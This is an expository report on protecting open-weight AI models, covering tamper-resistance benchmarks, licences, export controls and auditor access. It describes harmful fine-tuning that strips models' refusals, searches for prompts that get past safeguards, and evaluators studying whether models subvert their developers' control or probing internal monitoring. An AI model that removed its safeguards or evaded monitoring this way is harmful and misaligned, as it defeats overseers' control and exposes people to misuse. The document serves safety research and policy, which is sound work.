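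For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. A setting counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general exam, because a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost its knowledge is not very dangerous. The harm score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full, specific and convincing answer to harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Ordinary models of seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90, and a 70-billion-weight Llama reached 0.93 in a smaller trial with fewer settings.

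The published TAR model did somewhat better: its worst score was 0.12 below the undefended version's. But before any attack it scored only about 18% on the general exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. TAR reduced the average harm score after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. None of the seven defences reliably withstood the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

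Some defences helped against weaker attacks. A well-tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker was limited to 64 steps and a small share of harmful data, but the full-strength attack still succeeded. Such a defence could still prevent accidents. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the harm scores, so a company adapting a model for customer service could weaken its refusals without meaning to.

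*TamperBench* measures whether models still refuse harmful requests, which TAR was already weaker at preserving. It did not test models trained on filtered data, so it does not contradict the results in *Deep Ignorance*, which remain the best evidence that an open model can resist fine-tuning for long. Defences built against fine-tuning can also fail when a model is changed in other ways.

In a review of open-weight safety first circulated in 2025, Casper and colleagues note that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but that defences added after training last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour per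 chip.

Computing power is therefore not much of a barrier, though suitable training data might be. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless. Dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need, and it would stop being a barrier if one collection leaked, because every attacker could then use it.

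Developers have rarely used these methods, and few test what their models can do after tampering. A late-2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists open-weight releases from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba, all without tamper-resistant safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release, though Thinking Machines has since done something similar with Inkling.

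### Whether selective resistance is compatible with openness

Filtering fits existing ideas of openness fairly well. Every developer chooses what to train on, and nobody calls a model closed because its training data included little Welsh. Users of a filtered model start from the same weights as its developer and can add any knowledge they have the data for. The developer can also publish the filter, as the *Open Source AI Definition* requires and as O'Brien and colleagues did, though they withheld the documents it removed. Anyone could then train an unfiltered version, but they would have to pay for the whole training run.

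TAR is harder to reconcile with the freedom to modify a model for any purpose, because it makes some modifications fail by design. It also works only if the developer withholds the ordinary version. For example, a hardened copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct offers no protection while anyone can download Meta's original. For a new model, this would mean withholding the version that is easiest to change, which the GNU Project's definition of source code is meant to prevent.

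With either method, the developer decides which abilities users will find hard to restore. TAR's objective doesn't define harm, so the method works against whatever examples the developer supplies. Few people would object to using it against biological weapons, but a company could in principle also make a free model resist training on medical diagnosis, and then sell a medical version. Users could not easily discover this from the weights. They might notice only that the model got worse whenever they trained it on patient notes, and blame their own data. A developer who wants people to trust a hardened release should at least publish a list of what it resists.

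A published list would also let the people affected object. O'Brien and colleagues found little loss on school and college biology, but they reasonably left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with the threat questions. As a result, nobody has measured the loss for vaccine researchers, who are among the users most likely to notice it. These researchers can partly make up for it by giving the model relevant papers. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to sensitive documents only when it serves trusted users. With open weights, whoever holds the documents would have to do the vetting.

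Defenders in computer security would lose more. Someone protecting a hospital's old software has to find its flaws before an attacker does, and usually show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay to fix it. Moonshot's test measures these skills, and Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive security among the abilities that filtering may not be able to separate. A manual in the prompt is also a poorer substitute here than in biology, because much of this skill comes from practice.

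According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems. Moonshot's removal of hacking material reduces that benefit. The loss is small for now, because K3.1 Pro still solves four-fifths of the tasks and defenders can download DeepSeek's model instead, though so can attackers. If every developer of open models removed more of this material, the defenders hurt most would be those who cannot get or afford a stronger hosted model, or cannot send their code to one. A determined attacker with money could still train the missing skills back in.

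## Licences that restrict modification or use

Restrictive licences for open-weight models usually let people change the model but limit what they may use it for. Such a licence takes far less work than any technical defence, because the developer only has to attach terms to ordinary weights. The terms don't make the model any harder to retrain, so they work only if people choose to follow them or fear the consequences of breaking them.

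### How a licence binds users

A developer can enforce a licence through copyright or contract. If copyright protects a work, others need the owner's permission to copy it, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. A contract binds only users who agree to it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) treats clicking "I Accept", or using or distributing any part of the model, as agreement.

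Developers also require users to pass the terms on. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which Google last revised in April 2026, cover its open-weight Gemma models before Gemma 4. If a company fine-tunes Gemma 3 to answer tenants' questions and gives a copy to a housing association, it must supply Google's terms and include the use restrictions in its own agreement with the association as "an enforceable provision". The association must do the same if it shares the model. The GPL similarly requires anyone who redistributes the software to pass on the freedoms it grants.

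### What the clauses restrict

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people use, alter and share a model for any purpose not on a list of banned ones. BigScience, the research group that built BLOOM, wrote an influential early version in 2022. That licence prohibits, among other things, giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Daniel McDuff and co-authors counted about 40,000 software and model repositories under licences of this kind by the end of 2023.

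Meta's Llama 4 licence also bans certain uses, through a separate policy, and limits who may use the model. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Both of the Llama 4 models Meta released are multimodal. People in the EU may still use products that contain them, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that companies based elsewhere may sell such products there.

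Research-only licences are stricter. The French developer Mistral introduced one in 2024 that lets people modify a model and share the result, but only for research. Businesses need a separate licence.

Some developers also restrict distillation. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. The Llama 4 licence permits this, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" if it is distributed. Under Google's Gemma terms, a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma is a derivative, so it inherits Gemma's restrictions. Hosted services have tended to go further. The March 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited using the service to develop competing models.

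In 2026, Google and Meta both moved some models to the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no limits on what the model is used for. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the change for models of up to 31 billion weights. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Meta did the same for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that runs on one consumer graphics card. That October, Meta set stricter terms for a much larger model. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-weight model under a new Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers, but evidently not all, use it for free.

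| Terms | Modification | Purpose | Who may use the model | Models trained on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM's RAIL licence | Allowed | List of banned uses | Anyone | Inherit the restrictions |
| Llama 4 licence | Allowed, except removing safety measures | List of banned uses | The largest companies need permission, and the EU exclusion applies | Allowed if the name begins with "Llama" |
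| Gemma terms, before Gemma 4 | Allowed, except circumventing safety filters | List of banned uses | Anyone | Inherit the restrictions if built to perform similarly |
| Mistral's research licence | Allowed for research | Research only | Anyone | Allowed for research |
| Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Any | Anyone | Allowed |

Very few of these clauses limit modification itself. Meta's policy forbids people to remove or circumvent the model's safety measures, and Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* has a similar rule about safety filters. Both rules forbid what a technical lock on the weights would be meant to prevent. Google also requires people to mark the files they have changed, but this hardly restricts anyone, and Apache 2.0 requires the same. The other clauses apply equally to altered and unaltered copies, so someone who uses Llama 4 for fraud breaches its policy whether or not they have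 fine-tuned the model.

Some terms can also change after a model is downloaded. Google reserves the right to update its list of prohibited uses and to restrict use that breaches the terms, "remotely or otherwise". It could restrict use remotely on a hosted service, but not when the weights are an ordinary file on a private computer.

### Conflicts with the Open Source Definition

Clause 5 of the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Meta's user threshold and EU exclusion both conflict with this. Clause 6 forbids restricting the use of a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. Research-only terms break this rule, and so do the lists of banned uses in the RAIL, Llama and Gemma terms, even where nearly everyone would agree that a use is bad.

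The Open Source Initiative found that BLOOM and the coding model StarCoder2 would probably meet its AI definition if their developers changed the restrictive legal terms. The Initiative doesn't require the terms for weights to be a licence, but they must guarantee all four freedoms. A contributor to *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, wrote, "Open source should mean unrestricted use".

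Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, restrictions such as research-only terms and user thresholds also disqualify a licence from the Act's open-source exemption.

Defenders of responsible-use licences reply that developers know their models' weaknesses and shouldn't have to permit uses they consider dangerous. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Danish Contractor and co-authors argued that voluntary ethical guidelines are hard to enforce, but a licence can make the same principles legally binding. A developer can also write a licence straight away, while legislation may take years. A RAIL licence still lets people fine-tune a model for many harmless purposes, which a protected copy does not allow.

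This is a reasonable case for writing such a licence, but a weaker one for calling the result open source. The lists also ban uses that developers probably didn't mean to ban. For example, BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to interpret medical results, so a nurse can't use it to explain a test result to a patient. If every developer writes a different list, a company that merges models from three developers has to comply with all three lists, and each developer initially decides what its own list means.

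### Whether copyright protects weights

American copyright protects original expression by a human author. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone does not create a copyright, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the author must be human. A training program sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody chooses the individual numbers, so it is doubtful that anyone is their author. A developer could point to people's creative choices about the data and the design, but those choices shaped the training process, not the weights themselves.

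No court appears to have decided the question. Meta's licence avoids depending on the answer by granting permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", without specifying which rights Meta has. Trade-secret law stops protecting weights once a company publishes them.

Whether copyright protects model weights matters most for people who never agreed to the developer's terms. Suppose Ana accepts those terms, then posts the weights on a website without including the terms, and Ben downloads the file. If copyright protects the weights, Ben has copied them without valid permission and the developer can sue him. If it does not, the developer has a claim only against Ana, and may not know who she is.

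In a similar American case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), ProCD sold a telephone directory on disc under a licence that banned commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg put the listings online for paying customers. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but it enforced the licence against him as a contract. It also noted that the contract would not bind someone who found the disc in the street, which is the position Ben is in.

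Even the claim against Ana is uncertain, because federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that are really about copying. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. Enforcing a ban on using a model for fraud looks less like a copyright claim than enforcing a ban on copying it, so restrictions on what a model is used for may hold up better than restrictions on sharing it.

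Copyright also offers better remedies than contract law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that ignoring the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. The copyright owner can then ask a court to order the infringer to stop. For breach of contract, courts usually award money to cover the loss, and a developer who gave the model away would struggle to show a loss.

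### What happens to the terms in practice

The Llama 4 and Gemma terms both require a user to delete the model if the developer ends the licence over a breach, and the Gemma terms extend this to modified versions. But the developer first has to discover the breach. It can sometimes recognise a copied model that someone has published or sold, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's. If someone privately uses the model to write fraudulent emails, the developer has no weights to compare with its own.

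Meta's experience with its first LLaMA model shows how little a developer can do after a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly. Meta sent a copyright complaint to the code-sharing site GitHub, which took down a tool for downloading the weights, but they kept circulating.

A developer that discovers a breach of its licence may not be able to stop it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence work and described it in a published paper. Meta said that this use was unauthorised and violated its policy. But it could not take the model back, and a lawsuit in California would have been unlikely to deter the Chinese military.

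People also drop licence terms through carelessness. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tended to become more permissive as people fine-tuned and republished models, often in violation of the original terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), James Jewitt and co-authors found that in 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the application under a permissive licence.

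These studies compare the licences that people attach to their work, but do not observe how they use it. Someone who deletes a ban on fraud may never commit fraud. But the restrictions carry over only if each person passes them on. If a third of people fail to do this at each step, only about 30% of copies still carry the restrictions after three steps. Many people also break the rules openly. For example, Hugging Face hosts numerous versions of Llama whose makers advertise having removed its refusals.

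### Export controls after publication

Governments have powers that developers lack, including export controls, which restrict the movement of goods, services and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). But Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

His opening example concerns hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department claimed that giving access to a model is an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls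 this claim "novel", and an essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish it. Whatever its legal basis, the order took effect because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled.

American rules have largely not restricted published weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a January 2025 Commerce Department rule that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* reports that the department does not currently enforce the rule, and that open weights were excluded because nobody can practically contain them after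 publication.

Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024) reported Microsoft's view that a model counts as "published", and so falls outside the export regulations, only if it is available to the public "without limitation on distribution". On that reading, a developer whose licence limits who may receive a model, perhaps for safety reasons, might make the model subject to those regulations.

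The law can still require developers to get approval before publishing a model. In the United States, this may raise a free-speech problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building constitutional protections into any approval system either way.

Governments can put pressure on companies connected to a model after its publication. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) discusses measures that American officials have reportedly considered against Chinese models: sanctions, legal liability for American companies that host them, and adding their developers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Hosting companies are a promising target because they have addresses, bank accounts and customer records, and because large models are hard to run at home.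 Muse Spark Open, for example, needs two high-end Apple desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them, so most people will probably use it through one of the hosting services that Meta lists.

Such measures would still miss anyone with enough hardware of their own. Just Security also points out that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse, and would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. One country also cannot control supply alone. Lawfare noted that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence the day after the June order. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models, but argues that the law should require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

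### Whom licences deter

Licences work best against companies that a developer can identify and sue. A company with 700 million users cannot secretly build its main product on Llama 4, and its lawyers would forbid it. Smaller companies also have reasons to comply, since a customer or investor may ask which models they use and under what terms. Many would rather avoid unusual terms, and Google promotes Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 partly because its terms are "well-understood".

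A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network already risks prison, so breaching the licence adds almost nothing to his risk. He may be anonymous, have no money or live where an American court's judgment cannot be enforced. A licence therefore cannot replace a lock on the weights, which is meant to stop such people. But it can stop a legitimate company from selling a version of the model without its safeguards, and it gives a hosting service clear grounds to drop a customer who sells one.

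## Research and auditing without the ability to modify

Researchers routinely modify models to study them. They fine-tune them to bring out dormant abilities, switch parts off to learn what those parts do, and rerun stretches of training to see where a behaviour came from. A licence can forbid modification but still leaves researchers with the model's weights. A technical lock withholds the weights, so it prevents researchers from testing the effects of retraining as well as preventing criminals from retraining the model. Researchers could do some of this work without having the weights, if the developer let them.

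### What each task requires

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the techniques that auditors use and the access each one needs. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activity and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also discusses access to training data, code and the developer's own test results. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on 66 safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers to identify the access their work relied on. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer list for tests of dangerous abilities.

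The table draws on all three. A gradient shows how much a model's error would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

| Task | Querying | Reading internal activity | Computing gradients | Editing or fine-tuning | Seeing training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a model on a test | Needed | No | No | Helps | Helps |
| Searching by hand for prompts that get past safeguards | Needed | No | No | No | No |
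| Searching for such prompts automatically | Needed | Helps | Helps | No | No |
| Finding what a model represents internally | Needed | Needed | Helps | Helps | No |
| Testing whether an internal part causes a behaviour | Needed | Helps | Helps | Needed | No |
| Estimating the harm a model could do after retraining | Needed | No | No | Needed | No |
| Tracing a bias or an error to its source | Needed | Helps | Helps | Helps | Needed |
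| Studying how a model learns and forgets | Needed | Helps | No | Needed | Needed |

Fine-tuning uses gradients, but a hosted service can compute them without showing them to the researcher.

Researchers and auditors can do a good deal of work just by querying a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the minimum for a useful audit and points out that auditors get the answers the system would give in practice. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought there was still plenty of "low-hanging fruit" in testing models this way.

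However, querying can reveal a fault much more easily than it can rule one out, because nobody can try every prompt. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. To rule this out by querying, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. Access to the model's internal activity can provide stronger evidence than any number of these conversations. The auditor can train a small classifier to guess from that activity whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell, the model probably isn't keeping track of the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them.

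Researchers outside the large developers have mostly got this deeper access from open models. Of the 25 papers on interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) in Bucknall and Trager's sample, 14 used models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine used open models and two used a mixture. None relied only on a hosted interface. Of the papers on alignment (making models behave as intended), nearly three quarters involved fine-tuning. The sample dates from April 2023 and began with the publications of five organisations, so it is weak evidence of current proportions. But open models have since become more useful for such work. In a later review of open-weight safety, Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

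None of the techniques in the table requires a researcher to keep a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In principle, this allows every white-box technique on their list except copying the weights. A developer could therefore prevent the public from modifying a model and still let researchers modify it temporarily.

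### Two experiments that depended on modification

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make the model. Eric Wallace and co-authors at the company fine-tuned it to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it to do as well as possible on biology tasks relevant to weapons and on hacking exercises. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than other open models, but not by enough to change what was already available. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, later published a summary of its review of the method.

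Querying the finished model would not have shown OpenAI what the model could do after retraining, because its refusals would have hidden those abilities. The estimate depends on how well OpenAI retrained the model, and attackers may find better training methods later. Still, OpenAI had more computing power and expertise than nearly any attacker, and because the weights are public, anyone who doubts the result can try to do better.

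Researchers have also used modification to study how models learn. In 2024, Hoyeon Chang and co-authors continued training partly trained versions of Ai2's Olmo, adding passages about invented people and things to the ordinary training text. Because the facts were invented, the model could not have learned them earlier. Each time the model trained on a passage, it became more likely to complete a sentence about those facts correctly, then gradually lost most of that gain as it trained on other text. When passages were repeated, the gains built up faster than they faded. The gains faded faster when the repeated passages were exact copies than when they were paraphrases.

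This helps explain why models retain so little about obscure subjects, which may appear in the training data too rarely to make up for forgetting. For the experiment, Chang's group needed weights saved partway through training, the data that came next and the code to resume training. Someone with ordinary open weights could insert new facts by fine-tuning the finished model, but couldn't observe how the model had acquired its existing knowledge. An outsider could run OpenAI's test through a permissive hosted fine-tuning service, but Chang's experiment would require the developer to restart its own training run for them.

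### Interpreting a disguised model

Disguising a model might also make it harder to interpret. Florencio and Barton tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (June 2025), using GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million weights. A language model represents each token by a number. Florencio and Barton reassigned these numbers using a fixed, secret shuffle. They trained a new copy of the model from scratch on ten billion of the renumbered tokens and compared it with the standard GPT-2-small.

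Both models had to complete sentences such as "When Rosa and Tom reached the station, Tom gave the ticket to". The right answer is "Rosa", and other researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 finds it. Florencio and Barton measured how strongly each model preferred the right name to the wrong one and calculated how much each internal part contributed to that preference. They also ran the models on an altered sentence that led to the wrong answer, copied in pieces of activity from a successful run, and recorded which pieces restored the right answer.

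| What they looked for | Result in the disguised model |
|---|---|
| The route by which the model finds the name | Still visible, from the repeated name to the end of the sentence |
| The parts that contribute most to the answer | The same two units in layer 9 as in the ordinary model |
| The effect of copying activity into single units | Blurred, with no consistently helpful units |
| The layer at which the answer is settled | Later, with layers 9 to 11 still changing the result |
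| The activity of individual neurons | Different from the ordinary model |

The authors conclude that obfuscation hinders detailed analysis but still allows safety audits of the broad computation. They also say that it makes users' prompts harder to reconstruct, though they report results only for the name task.

This is weak evidence about locked releases. The two models came from separate training runs on different text, and such models usually differ internally even if nobody disguises them. The numbers that stand for tokens are arbitrary in any model, so shuffling them before training should make little difference to what the model learns. It is also unclear why the same two units in layer 9 stood out, since the units in a layer have no natural order. The researchers could also read and edit all of the disguised model's activity, which a lock might prevent.

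In the experiment, anyone who knows the secret order can translate the token numbers back. A developer who disguised a model in a similarly reversible way could therefore give the key only to auditors, although a leaked key would undo the disguise for every copy.

### Fine-tuning services and research interfaces

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build research interfaces that identify the exact model, keep old versions available, show the probability of each possible next token and allow fine-tuning. The interfaces would also offer related models of different sizes, so researchers could see at what size an ability appears. Services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker already allow hosted fine-tuning, and OpenAI offered it for GPT-3.5.

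A hosted service is least suitable for the test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because estimating the worst case requires training a model to be harmful, which the host's monitoring is meant to stop. The host would need to make exceptions for people it trusts. Researchers also need to know what the service does to the model. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, who was studying how models respond to fine-tuning, said the project was impossible without a practical way to do the fine-tuning. The largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune.

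Interfaces that give researchers access to a model's internal activity are technically feasible. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, hosts large open models and lets researchers read and edit their internal activity remotely. Offering the same access to a model whose weights are secret is riskier, because detailed readings can reveal the weights. Casper and colleagues say that designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface is an open research problem. In their partial solution, auditors get full access to a mock model, develop their tests on it, and send the finished tests to the developer to run on the real one. This would work well for planned measurements, but less well for exploratory work, where researchers choose each test based on earlier results.

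Developers may have their own reasons to solve these problems. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post, argues that AI companies will increasingly want to limit how much they must trust their employees. They would then need secure ways for staff to fine-tune and study models, and could cheaply extend these to outsiders. The discussion also shows that access was uneven in mid-2026. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards, but another evaluator, Apollo Research, could not get Anthropic's Fable without the filters that restrict work on AI research. One commenter said that safeguards against hacking had become a serious obstacle to safety experiments.

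### Audits in protected environments

Developers can also let auditors work on their premises, on machines that don't allow copying and under confidentiality agreements like those that bind employees. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site access gives auditors more freedom than a remote interface, with less risk of a leak, but they have to travel and the developer has to let them in.

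A trusted execution environment, which is an isolated area inside a chip, could let an auditor test a model privately. The developer would load the weights, the auditor would load a secret set of test questions, and an approved program would release only the scores. The developer could not train the model to pass the test, because it would never see the questions. If the program also reported a fingerprint of the weights file, the auditor could confirm that the model under test was the one the public would get. The program could also fine-tune a temporary copy, test it and delete it.

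Charnock and colleagues think such tools could allow deep access without exposing sensitive information, but that they probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations. They also say that current secure enclaves require all parties to be online at once. On data-centre hardware, speed should be less of a problem than they suggest. Agreeing on the program is harder, because each side has to inspect the code for ways the other could extract its secrets, and an auditor who wants to try something new has to repeat the process.

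Little of this work is about models on other people's machines. A paper on securing third-party access from RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, covers only closed models. A protected copy falls between closed and open models. Its developer could give auditors the original weights, as with a closed model, but users would also need assurance that the protected copy was made from the weights the auditors examined.

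### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wanted evaluators who own no shares in the company they assess to study that information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

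On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them in more detail.

| Evaluator | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access for six people | Anthropic has no veto but can require redaction of some sensitive findings |
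| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, studied by six people over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Independent publication, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, reviewed on site over six weeks | Findings for the company and the public |
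| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic's terms for METR protect unwelcome findings unusually strongly. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot block the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

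OpenAI's terms are more complicated. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how a redaction affects its findings. It cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo's right to disclose these limits matters a great deal because it at least lets readers see where evidence is missing.

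OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, though he praises the choice of evaluators and welcomes the work. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. METR will study only one training run in the first phase, though it can set its own priorities within that run.

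### Whether supervised access can replace open weights

Supporters of supervised access argue that it can reveal things no download would contain. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests on a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before release, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors that use. Publishing weights would not have helped with two METR projects. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. In the other project, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

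Critics object that the developer decides who gets this access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers enforcing their terms could suspend researchers' accounts for testing models, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that universities, government bodies or civil-society groups decide who gets access, to reduce favouritism. Even chosen evaluators may get too little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

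Results from hosted models are also hard to repeat. Mozilla found that most developers did not make versions clear or stable enough for reproducible research. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method, which he could have checked with a full release. After publication, he learned that the developer hadn't used that method.

Redaction causes a similar problem for embedded evaluators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report. In August 2026, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and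 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned this only because an outsider had seen the private report, and readers still have to rely on METR's account because they can't see the figures.

Supervised access is better for checking how a company handles models it has not released, and open weights are better for finding problems that no approved evaluator thought to look for. Six people at a company cannot match thousands of researchers with different interests, some of whom distrust the company. Open models also help researchers find flaws in closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had first developed them on open models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the Anthropic arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes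 reported.

A developer that publishes ordinary weights can also give evaluators supervised access. If it publishes a locked model instead, it has to rely on that access for any research or auditing that the lock prevents.

### What each locked release would allow

The next table shows which of these kinds of access each form of release allows. It leaves out training data because a developer can publish or withhold it under any form.

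| Release | Querying | Reading activity | Computing gradients | Editing or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised weights, as in TaylorMLP | Yes, but slowly | Yes, between layers | Yes, in principle | Activity, but not the original weights |
| Whole model in a TEE | Yes | If the approved program allows it | If the approved program allows it | If the approved program allows it |
| Model split between a TEE and a GPU | Yes | Depends on the masks | Not without the TEE's help | Not without the TEE's help |
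| Encrypted weights | If the developer decrypts the answers | No | No | No |
| Obfuscated program | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weights trained to resist fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less effective on restricted subjects |
| Open weights with a restrictive licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the terms |

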